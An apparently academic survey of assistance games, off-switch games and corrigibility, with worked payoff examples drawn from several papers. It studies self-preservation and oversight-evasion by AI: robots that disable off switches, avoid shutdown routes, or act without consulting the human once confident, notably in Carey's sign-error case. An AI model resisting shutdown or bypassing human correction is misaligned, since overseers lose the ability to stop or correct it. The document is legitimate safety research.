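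The accurate model does worse here because the robot has the wrong prior. People wanted B twice as often as A, and with a prior of 2/3 for B the accurate model would do as well as the other. The example proves that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring what people want, though it may not explain why this happened with real people. It also shows that a robot choosing a best response needs both a good forecast of behaviour and information about how common different wishes are.

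### A game with blocks

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds, arguing that it gives the human more control over the outcome whether or not its model of her is accurate. In their main example, a human and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more, with the human going first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

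| Human's block, robot's block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts out giving the wide shape a probability of 0.2. A literal human who wants the wide shape always puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she is equally likely to put it at the side or on top, since either order would work if she were building alone. A literal robot that sees a side block therefore raises the probability of the wide shape to

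0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the human puts her own block on top, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. The robot builds the tall shape in both cases, and a human who wants the wide shape cannot prevent this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

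If the literal robot's prior for the wide shape is b, a side block can raise its belief in that shape to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes the human to be. This stays below one half whenever b is below one third. The limit exists because the robot assumes the human is acting alone, and someone acting alone might put a block at the side for either shape.

A pedagogic human can give the two actions different meanings. The derivation starts from a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. At one error level, the robot would answer a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. A human who wants the wide shape then expects a reward of 0.68 from a side block and −0.24 from a top block, while one who wants the tall shape expects 1.32 from a side block and 1.76 from a top block. So she puts her block at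 the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. If the robot never made mistakes, she would be indifferent between the two placements for either shape, and the code wouldn't arise in this way.

A pragmatic robot expects this code, so it takes a side block to mean the wide shape and a top block to mean the tall one. The expected payoffs of the four pairings follow from the reward table:

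| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With the literal robot, the human gets 2 when she wants the tall shape and 0 when she wants the wide one, so she averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and teaching doesn't help. With the pragmatic robot, a pedagogic human always gets 2. A literal human gets 2 when she wants the wide shape, but when she wants the tall one she puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot then completes the wide shape. She averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

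### Control and teaching

The pragmatic robot in this game puts its block at the side whatever the human does. If she put hers at the side, this completes the wide shape, and if she put hers on top, it completes the tall one, so her block decides which shape they build. The literal robot changes its action in response to hers, but in a way that cancels the effect of her choice.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are therefore right that the pragmatic robot lets the human redirect it at once, whatever it believed at the start. A human who wants the wide shape can get it even if the robot was almost sure she wanted the tall one. But this control helps her only if she knows how to use it. If a literal human has the pragmatic robot instead of the literal one, her payoff rises from 0 to 2 when she wants the wide shape and falls from 2 to 1 when she wants the tall one. She wants the tall shape four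 times as often, so she loses on average. Milli and Dragan warn about this mistake of pairing a pragmatic robot with a literal human, and giving her more options doesn't remove it.

The advantage also depends on the robot's prior. If the literal robot gives the wide shape a probability above one third, it answers every block with a side block, just as the pragmatic robot does. A pedagogic human then gets 2 from either robot.

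Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that their method finds an optimal pair in one round when each possible wish has actions that signal only that wish, and the human loses no reward by signalling. Here she loses none because she can build the tall shape in either order. The office-supplies game wouldn't qualify, since the human gives up a little of her own production to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave the case where one action fits several wishes for future work. They tested the method by calculating what the robot would believe, without human participants.

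### When a team member may lapse

Bacharach's (1999) team reasoners allow for partners who may not do their part. They compare protocols, which are plans for what each person should do if she reasons as a member of the team.

Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, a lecture course, work through a case with two colleagues who can each work hard or do the minimum. Each has a one-third chance of acting as a team member and otherwise does the minimum. Their average payoff is 3 if both work hard, 2 if one does and 1 if neither does. A protocol that tells both to work hard has an expected payoff of

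4/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 3 ≈ 1.67

A protocol that assigns hard work to only one of them gives 1.33, and one that assigns it to neither gives 1. One hard worker is better than none, so a team member should work hard even though her colleague probably won't.

In the block game, the robot can do harm by carrying out its part alone. Suppose the robot always follows the plan, while the human teaches with probability ω and otherwise acts literally. The pragmatic plan then has an expected payoff of

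2.0ω + 1.2(1 − ω) = 1.2 + 0.8ω

The best plan with a literal robot gives 1.6 whether or not she teaches, so a team reasoner should choose the pragmatic plan if ω is above one half.

An individual best responder compares the same two payoffs, so it also switches at one half. But in the button game, the team reasoner switched at five sixths and the best responder at one half.

The two games differ in what a cooperative human would do under each plan. In the button game, she would use whichever code the plan called for. In the block game, her best actions with either robot are side for the wide shape and top for the tall one. So a team reasoner gains nothing there by counting on her to adapt, and it makes the same calculation as an individual reasoner.

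An unreliable partner therefore isn't enough to distinguish the team reading from the individual reading. If an experimenter varied ω in the block game and saw the robot switch at one half, she would learn nothing about how it reasons. To find out, she would need a game in which a cooperative human would behave differently under different plans.

Sugden's kind of team reasoner needs assurance about the others, so it would behave differently even in the block game. With ω at 0.9, it would still not act on the pragmatic plan, although the plan would be worth 1.92 instead of 1.6. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that Sugden requires assurance because he thinks nobody should end up worse off through team reasoning. A robot that shares the human's payoff is in no danger of being exploited, but Sugden's condition would protect a literal human who wants the tall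 shape, since she is the one who loses when the robot wrongly assumes that she is teaching.

According to Gold, people can get this assurance from public commitments or from repeated experience of how others behave. A robot could get some of it by keeping records. If its owner has never put her block at the side when she wanted the tall shape, she is probably using the code.

According to Gold, Bacharach noted in passing that ω is the product of the probability v that someone identifies with the group and the probability p that she then reasons as a team member. A designer who wants to estimate ω has to consider both, since an owner might see the robot as a partner and still not work out how to teach it. In Ho's experiment, everyone in the teaching group had a reason to teach, and the pedagogic model best described 70 per cent of them. If we use that figure for p, v has to be above 0.71 for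 ω to exceed one half. This is only a rough illustration, because the figure comes from a different task, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't assume the human will teach.

Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach, perhaps by making robots simpler, instead of giving robots more elaborate assumptions about people. In the block game, the designer could tell the owner that the robot always puts its block at the side. The owner would then put her block on top whenever she wanted the tall shape, and the pair would get 2 every time without the robot inferring anything from her actions.

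## Why does the robot let itself be switched off?

In the block game, a person could redirect the robot only by choosing her own block carefully. An off switch is a simpler way to correct the robot, but it works only if the robot leaves it alone, and a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable it. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even a robot that places no value on its own survival may disable the switch, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

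*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a small assistance game in which the robot does better by leaving the off switch to the human, because it is unsure what she wants but expects that she knows. An agent that cares only about maximizing the human's reward would do the same, although this sounds like the behaviour of a considerate teammate.

### Act, switch off or wait

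The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, which may be positive or negative, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It acts at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It switches itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It proposes the action and waits. The human then permits it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

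Let π(U) be the probability that the human permits an action worth U. Waiting has an expected payoff of E[π(U)U], because the pair gets U when she permits the action and nothing when she doesn't. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human permits the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. With such a human, Δ is never negative:

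1. Waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. In other words, it always yields the larger of U and 0.
2. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U, so waiting is worth at least as much as acting.
3. It is never less than 0 either, so waiting is worth at least as much as switching off.

Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is good, and let L be the probability that it is bad times the average loss when it is bad. With a rational human, waiting is worth G, acting is worth G − L, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is therefore better than acting by L and better than switching off by G, and the incentive to wait, Δ, is the smaller of these two gains. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, both gains are positive and waiting is strictly best, however confident the robot is that the action is good.

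The result changes if the robot is certain of U. Suppose it knows that the action is worth 5 and expects the human to permit it with probability 0.9. Waiting is then worth 4.5, so the robot does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U has no reason to prefer waiting, and is willing to wait only if the human is sure to choose correctly. They conclude that a robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about what the human wants, together with its trust in her to act on it.

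Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach the same conclusion in a version of the game where the human first tells the robot some of her preferences. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences in each. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utility never deferred to her, whereas robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

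### Learning from the switch

The proof resembles a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. If someone maximizes expected utility and can learn something before choosing, without losing anything by waiting, then on average she does at least as well as she would by choosing immediately, because she can ignore what she learned. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative.

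Without a chance to learn, the robot's uncertainty would make no difference. It would treat an action worth anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely, like an action certain to be worth 10. For waiting to help, the human's choice must also depend on U. If a random event unrelated to U left the robot running with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which can't be more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

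Russell's example is an AI assistant, Rob, that can book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through it and adds a second case in which Rob is more confident that Alice wants the hotel. In both cases, every value in the stated range is equally likely.

| | Worth −40 to 60 | Worth −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice wants the hotel | 60% | 90% |
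| Average value if she wants it | 30 | 45 |
| Average value if she doesn't | −20 | −5 |
| Rob books at once | 10 | 40 |
| Rob proposes the hotel and waits | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |
| Incentive to wait, Δ | 8 | 0.5 |

Rob should wait in both cases, but in the second it gains very little, because Alice would seldom object and a hotel she disliked would do her little harm. Rob should ask only if the gain outweighs the harm of interrupting her. If that harm is 1, Rob should still ask in the first case but not in the second. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking does any harm at all, a robot that is certain of her preferences never asks, even if she is perfectly rational.

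### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether she wants the hotel or not. Waiting has an expected payoff of

(1 − ε)G − εL

In the first case G is 18 and L is 8, so waiting is worth 18 − 26ε. This beats booking at once if ε is below 8/26, or about 0.31. In the second case waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which beats booking only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 0.012. So Rob should consult Alice in the first case even if she gets three answers in ten wrong, but in the second it shouldn't consult her if she gets two in a hundred wrong.

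Neth uses the second case to show that deferring to Alice differs from learning from her. Suppose ε is 0.02 and Alice rejects the hotel. The probability that she doesn't want it is now 84 per cent, but booking it still has an expected value of about 2.8, because she would gain 45 on average if she had answered wrongly and lose 5 if she had answered correctly. Rob would therefore book the hotel whatever she answered. If Rob can ignore her answer after hearing it, its expected payoff is 40, the same as without asking. If it has to obey her, the payoff falls to about 39.7. Good's theorem guarantees that listening to Alice won't lower the expected payoff, but that guarantee doesn't extend to obeying her.

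A fixed error rate makes Alice as likely to get an important decision wrong as a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a noisily rational human, who permits an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The larger β is, the more mistakes Alice makes. She permits an action worth 0 half the time, an action worth β 73 per cent of the time, and an action worth 3β 95 per cent of the time. If β is 10 in the first hotel case, she gives the wrong answer about 14 per cent of the time. But most of her mistakes concern hotels that matter little to her, so waiting is still worth about 16.5. If she were wrong 14 per cent of the time about every hotel, waiting would be worth only 14.4. In the second case, with the same β, the value of waiting falls to about 39.5, so Rob should book without asking.

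When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overruling what it would have done without her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if her corrections were independent of U. In the first term, π′(U) is the rate at which the probability that she permits the action rises with its value. The robot has the most reason to wait when it is very uncertain about U and she responds strongly to how good the action is.

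Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. The car has little doubt that it should drive her there safely. Even if something is wrong with its driving, the toddler is unlikely to understand the problem or respond sensibly. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without the normal distribution and the formula for noisy choice. As the human has only two possible answers, any kind of irrationality amounts to some chance of giving the wrong one. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. If r₊ is her chance of permitting a good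 action and r₋ her chance of stopping a bad one, waiting is better than acting when

r₋L > (1 − r₊)G

Asking therefore does harm only when Alice turns down a hotel she would have liked. If she approves one she will dislike, Rob has lost nothing by asking, because it would have booked the hotel anyway. If she always turns down the bad hotels, Rob should ask in the first case unless she also turns down more than 44 per cent of the good ones. In the second case the limit is 1.2 per cent.

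Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her, and therefore treat the game as non-cooperative. Benavoli and colleagues find this artificial, and instead model humans who want the better option but may misjudge which one it is. The robot's calculation is the same in both models if the error rates are the same, but the choice of model matters for whether we can see the robot as a team member. Alice and Rob still share an objective if she misreads the hotel's description, but not if she wants the worse hotel.

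### Evidence or a part in the plan?

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell counts the off-switch game as an assistance game. He says the players share a goal because the AI's job is to serve the person. This is compatible with reading the robot either as a team member or as a maximizer of the human's reward.

According to the individual reading, Rob predicts how Alice will answer and chooses its best response. Her answer is evidence about U, because the booking is probably good for her if she lets it go ahead and probably bad if she stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain their theorem in much the same way.

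According to the team reading, Rob looks for the best combination of a rule for Alice and an action for itself. These are the expected payoffs in the first hotel case:

| Alice's rule | Rob books at once | Rob waits | Rob does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the hotel only if she wants it | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Always approve | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always reject | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve the hotel only if she doesn't want it | 10 | −8 | 0 |

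The best combination is worth 18, and Rob's part in it is to wait. If Alice makes mistakes at rate ε, this combination is worth 18 − 26ε, and booking at once is still worth 10. The team reasoner therefore stops asking when ε reaches 0.31, as the individual reasoner does. In the second hotel case, both stop at 0.012.

The team reasoner and the individual reasoner agree in the hotel case because Alice answers last and knows what the hotel is worth to her. A cooperative Alice would try to approve a good hotel and reject a bad one under any plan, so both robots use the same π(U). The common payoff doesn't fully explain the agreement, since the hotel case is more like the block game than the button game, where the two robots had different thresholds.

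The table does contain a poor equilibrium. If Alice's rule is to reject everything, Rob should book without asking, and if Rob never asks, her rule does no harm. But a rational Alice wouldn't reject a hotel she wanted if Rob did ask. A robot that knows she is rational can ignore this equilibrium, however it reasons.

An experimenter can't tell whether Rob is a team reasoner or an individual reasoner by making it less confident in Alice's answers and seeing when it stops asking. A team reasoner that overlooked her mistakes would keep asking longer, but so would an individual reasoner that believed she never made any.

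### When waiting sends a signal

So far, the human has known everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study games in which the robot also has private information. They look for the optimal pair of policies, as a team reasoner would, and find that the robot's policy in that pair may be to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

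In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the payoffs below, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
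| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. In the optimal pair of policies, she follows the same rule, but the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises the expected payoff to 1.75, because she no longer stops legacy code on version 1.0, where it works.

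An individual reasoner that expects her to follow this rule would make the same choices. But she can now infer from the question that the code is modern, which Garber and colleagues describe as implicit communication. Like the buttons in the button game, this signal could mean the opposite. In another equilibrium, worth only 0.75, the assistant asks only about legacy code, and she agrees on version 1.0 and refuses on version 2.0.

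The two readings can therefore lead to different behaviour. A team reasoner asks only about modern code, as the best plan requires. An individual reasoner's choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to her taking a question to mean modern code rather than legacy code. It asks about modern code when q is above one half and about legacy code when q is below one quarter. Between those values it asks about neither, so the team reasoner is more deferential there.

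The opposite happens in another of their examples, which has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

In the optimal pair, the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The person refuses on version 1.0 and otherwise agrees, for an expected payoff of 4/3. There is again a second equilibrium, in which the assistant asks only about type A and she refuses only on version 1.1. Let q now be the assistant's probability that she takes a question to mean type B. An individual reasoner asks about both types when q is between 3/8 and 2/3. A team reasoner still asks only about type B, so it defers less here. Team reasoning can therefore make a robot ask more or less often, depending on which joint plan has the highest payoff.

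Garber and colleagues use this second example to show that a better-informed human may get a less deferential assistant. If she knew only the first digit of the version number, the best plan would have the assistant ask every time, with an expected payoff of 1. When she knows the full number, the assistant does better by running type A without asking.

### Do teammates owe each other a say?

One might object that teammates owe each other a say in what they do together, and that these calculations leave this out. If Alice and Rob are planning her trip together, perhaps Rob shouldn't book a hotel without asking her, even if she makes so many mistakes that asking lowers the expected payoff.

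This may be true of human teams, but it adds to team reasoning the premise that each member is entitled to a say even when consulting her makes the expected result worse for the team. The premises in Gold and Sugden's scheme concern who belongs to the group, whether they identify with it, what they want for it and which combination of actions is best. None includes this entitlement, so if the best combination has Rob booking at once, it follows from the scheme that Rob should book at once. Gilbert's theory, in which members of a group have obligations to one another, is a more promising basis for the premise, but the definition of an assistance game doesn't create such obligations.

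We could add the value of being consulted to Alice's payoff. If being asked is worth 1 to her, waiting in the second hotel case is worth 41.5 − 41ε, and Rob should ask as long as ε is below about 0.037. But the same threshold applies to a robot that reasons as an individual, because Alice's wish to be consulted is now part of the reward that both kinds of robot maximize.

Alternatively, we could require Rob to ask first, whatever the payoff. An individual can follow such a rule too. A travel agent may have to get a client's consent before booking a hotel, but she can do so without thinking of the client and herself as "we".

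The assistance game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates the human's preferences about shutdown from her preferences about the robot's actions, and neither should depend on the other. She sends the robot a shutdown command along with her preferences about what it should do. The robot's objective is still to satisfy her preferences, so it needn't think of itself as her teammate to respect the command.

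A strict rule of asking and obeying can leave the human worse off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her orders literally. They still suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. In the second hotel case with an error rate of 10 per cent, always obeying Alice is worth 36.4 instead of 40. Someone might reasonably accept that loss to give Alice the final decision about her own trip. But the rule would need an exception for the driverless car, because otherwise the toddler could switch it off.

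## What keeps the robot open to correction once it is confident?

Rob asks Alice about the hotel because it is unsure whether she wants it, so the better it knows her, the less reason it has to ask. Suppose Rob always expects a hotel to be worth 10 to her, as in the first hotel case, but gradually narrows the range of possible values. If every value from 10 − w to 10 + w is equally likely, and w is at least 10, the incentive to wait for a perfectly rational Alice is

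Δ = (w − 10)² / 4w

| Possible values | Incentive to wait, Δ | Rob should ask if Alice's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 1.25 | 10% |
| −2 to 22 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, Rob is sure that Alice wants the hotel. If she ever makes mistakes, Rob expects that asking her can only do harm, so it acts without asking. That is fine if Rob is right about what she wants, but otherwise Alice has lost her chance to correct it.

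### When there is nothing left to learn

Critics of assistance games argue that once a robot has learned all it can from the human, it has no further reason to let her correct it. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. In an invented example, an owner wants one of three things, all equally likely. The pair gets 10 if the robot pursues the right one and 0 if it pursues a wrong one. If the owner switches the robot off, she does the job herself for a payoff of 6, because she knows what she wants but is less capable than the robot.

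1. If the robot can only act on a guess or let her switch it off, guessing is worth 3⅓ and being switched off is worth 6. The robot lets her switch it off.
2. The robot may also be able to keep running, watch her until it knows what she wants, and then pursue that. If the delay takes off 1, this is worth 9.
3. Once the robot knows what she wants, letting her switch it off would reduce the payoff from 10 to 6, and she can't tell it anything new.
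4. A robot that foresees all this has a reason to avoid the switch from the start, because it can't learn while it is off.

A designer can't stop the argument at step 2 by making the robot believe that it can't learn what the human wants. Her reaching for the switch gives the robot a reason to stop only if her behaviour reflects her wishes, and in that case the robot can learn them by watching her. Uncertainty that no observation could remove doesn't help either, because the robot would average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal.

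Defenders of assistance games reply that we should ask whether the robot is right. Suppose its prior gave some probability to what the owner really wants, and its model of her behaviour is accurate. If it has learned everything and still expects shutdown to make things worse for her, it is probably correct, and she gets 10 instead of 6. If it is mistaken, the designer should look for the fault in its prior, its model or its calculations.

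A theorem in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) supports this reply. It gives conditions under which the robot in an assistance game shuts down whenever it is certain that a vigilant human would ask it to. A human is vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever she expects it to be better than letting the robot continue. The robot must be able to control its own shutdown, and it must know everything she has observed and the hidden quantity on which her preferences depend, so it must know what she wants. She must also not ask for shutdown when she doesn't need it.

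The critics can accept all of this and still object that the reply assumes the designers got the prior right. They wanted a robot that accepts correction as protection in case the prior is wrong. More data won't necessarily fix a bad prior. If Alice always books cheap hotels, she may prefer them, or she may not know that her employer would pay for better ones. Her bookings fit both explanations, so Rob needs a correct model of her mistakes to tell them apart.

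### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works out what a single programming error can do in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action, which the robot treats as evidence about θ. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has typed the wrong sign, in which case the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

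The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. It also expects her to recommend the risky action whatever θ is, so if she recommends the safe one, the robot concludes that she has made one of her occasional mistakes. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the pair loses 50. These losses lower the expected payoff by 2.5, which the other games can't make up because none has a payoff above 2.

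An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it carries on. The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the robot has the right probabilities for what the human wants. Carey adds that a wrong prior or a badly chosen discount factor could cause the same problem, and points out that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed.

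Milli and colleagues had suggested testing for such errors by having the robot obey orders for a while, then check how well its model predicts them. This could well catch the wrong sign, since the faulty robot doesn't expect anyone to recommend the safe action except by mistake. But Carey argues that a test for some errors doesn't make the robot any less resistant to correction when it has others. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot's growing unwillingness to defer is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey holds. They disagree largely about how often the robot's model will be right. Disobeying a mistaken human helps her if the model is right, but if it is wrong, her orders may be the only thing that can prevent a loss of 50.

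### When the robot can't rely on learning

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot wants to learn and trusts itself to do it properly. Neth questions both assumptions. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to conditionalize, that is, to update its probabilities exactly as the evidence requires. Exact conditionalization is NP-hard in general, so real machines will have to approximate it. A sensible robot would also allow for the possibility that its updating mechanism could break. Neth points out that if a robot assigns any positive probability to updating wrongly, there are situations in which it should refuse free information.

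Designers might also want a robot that is more cautious than an expected-utility maximizer. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of choice that can give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and people who follow it sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them. Suppose a hotel is worth 50 to Alice if she would like it and −100 if she wouldn't. She approves one in ten of the hotels that Rob proposes, and would like nine in ten of those but only half of the rest. The expected payoff of asking is 0.1 × (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100) = 3.5. A cautious Rob might instead start from the worst outcome and multiply each improvement on it by the square of its probability:

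−100 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.09² × 50 ≈ −1.6

Here 0.99 is the probability of getting at least 0, and 0.09 is the probability of getting 50. Doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob doesn't ask. It doesn't book the hotel either, because booking without asking is worth about −56. Rob's aversion to information makes it useless in this example, but not defiant.

These objections are weaker if Alice never makes mistakes and Rob has to obey her. Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives in every possible case, so even a very cautious robot can accept it. Rob also doesn't have to update its probabilities to obey. Neth notes in a footnote that it matters whether Alice's answer takes effect automatically or Rob chooses again after hearing it.

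But Alice's answers can mislead Rob, and the previous section showed how few mistakes it takes for a confident Rob to stop asking. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. We can't safely make Rob ignore these possibilities, because it needs to understand people accurately for the rest of its work.

Neth agrees that Rob is right not to rely on unreliable answers if its prior is reasonable. But designers turned to the off-switch game because a correct reward function is hard to write down, and a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. With a strange prior, Rob might be confident in a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky orange forever (Russell's example), and carry it out without asking. Even if such cases are rare, a single irreversible mistake may be unacceptable.

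Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon answer several of these points in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their simulations, robots that updated their beliefs only approximately still did better than one that ignored its uncertainty. They also prove that a human has no incentive to lie to a robot that maximizes her payoff. This covers strategic lies between one human and one robot, but not self-deception or honest mistakes. They accept that nobody has settled how a robot should keep updating its beliefs over time.

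### When each knows something the other doesn't

Garber and colleagues showed that when the robot and the human have different private information, the robot can bypass the human even if neither has made a mistake. This is especially a problem for the hope that team reasoning will keep the robot deferential, because the team's best plan has the robot go ahead without the human. In the other cases, we could blame the robot's mistakes or its doubts about the human. The optimal pair in the file-deletion game is also unique, so Gold and Sugden's scheme applies without a tie-breaking rule.

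The theorem in *Human Control* doesn't apply here because it requires the robot to know what the human has observed, and the robot doesn't know which version of the operating system she has. Benavoli and colleagues suggest studying such games with solution concepts designed for coalitions. That alone seems unlikely to restore deference, since Garber and colleagues already choose the pair of policies that is best for both players together.

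Letting the assistant share information would help more. In the file-deletion game, always asking is worth 1 and the optimal pair gets 1.75. If the assistant could tell her without penalty which kind of code it had, she would approve only the two combinations that are worth 3 and 5, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass her only because it can't tell her what it knows.

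### Would a team member keep to its role?

The team reading seems to offer a way out. On the individual reading, Rob works out afresh whether to ask each time it learns something. A team member, one might think, sticks to the role it has agreed to. We can put the argument like this:

1. Alice and Rob adopt the best joint plan while Rob is still unsure what she wants.
2. In that plan, Rob proposes hotels and Alice decides.
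3. A team member does its part in the plan without recalculating whether that part is still best.
4. So Rob goes on asking after it has become confident.

This goes beyond Gold and Sugden's scheme, which tells each member to do her part but doesn't discuss when she may reconsider it. In a correctly specified game it also fails, because of the second premise. The best joint plan covers every situation, so it already says what Rob should do once it is confident. If Alice errs 5 per cent of the time, the plan they make on the first day tells Rob to ask while the possible values run from −10 to 30, and to book without asking once they run only from −2 to 22. (This ignores anything Rob might still learn from her answers.)

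Recalculating can't improve on the best plan. Suppose it could, so that after some possible series of events, Rob could raise the expected payoff by departing from its part of the plan. Then adding that departure to the plan for those events, and changing nothing else, would produce a plan with a higher expected payoff than the best one, which is impossible. So a robot that sticks to the plan and one that recalculates do equally well, as long as Alice does her part and the model is correct.

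They could instead adopt a plan in which Rob always asks. In the narrow range, that plan is worth 9.575 per hotel instead of 10, so a team that trusted its model wouldn't choose it.

A team that doubted its model might. Suppose the designer thinks there is a small probability δ that Rob's confidence is misplaced and the hotels it is so sure about are really worth −50 to Alice. If she still errs 5 per cent of the time, the two plans have these expected payoffs:

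- Always ask: 9.575(1 − δ) − 2.5δ
- Book without asking: 10(1 − δ) − 50δ

Asking is better if δ is above about 0.9 per cent. If Rob shared this doubt, it would also ask when reasoning as an individual. A fixed role makes a difference when the designer has a doubt that Rob lacks, as with Carey's sign error. It also matters that the designer does the planning, because a faulty robot would use the wrong formula to look for the best pair of policies and conclude that its role was to take the risky action.

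Alternatively, the designer can give the human authority that doesn't depend on the payoff. Carey tests this by having the programmers make the robot stop whenever the human tells it to. The human can then recommend the safe action first and shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one takes the risky action, but she can then stop it, so it earns 0. The expected payoff rises to 0.9.

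But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where she can stop it, it takes that route, and the expected payoff is negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a working robot would then shut down too instead of doing its work. Carey also tries a form of utility indifference, in which a robot that shuts down receives whatever it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but the robot avoids the button if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else. The robot's role therefore has to include leaving the human able to tell it to stop, as well as stopping when told.

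### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds both duties into the assistant's objective. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for approval, and it can also send the human messages. It maximizes a weighted sum of five separate scores, from the most heavily weighted to the least:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off.
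2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
5. The task: how useful the result is to the human.

The weights are far enough apart that the lower-weighted scores can't together outweigh deference. Suppose task utility lies between −50 and 50 and the weights are 203, 103, 102, 101 and 1. By waiting instead of acting, the assistant gains 2 × 203 = 406 points for deference. It loses at most 204 points for truthfulness, 101 for caution and 100 for the task, or 405 in all, so it waits.

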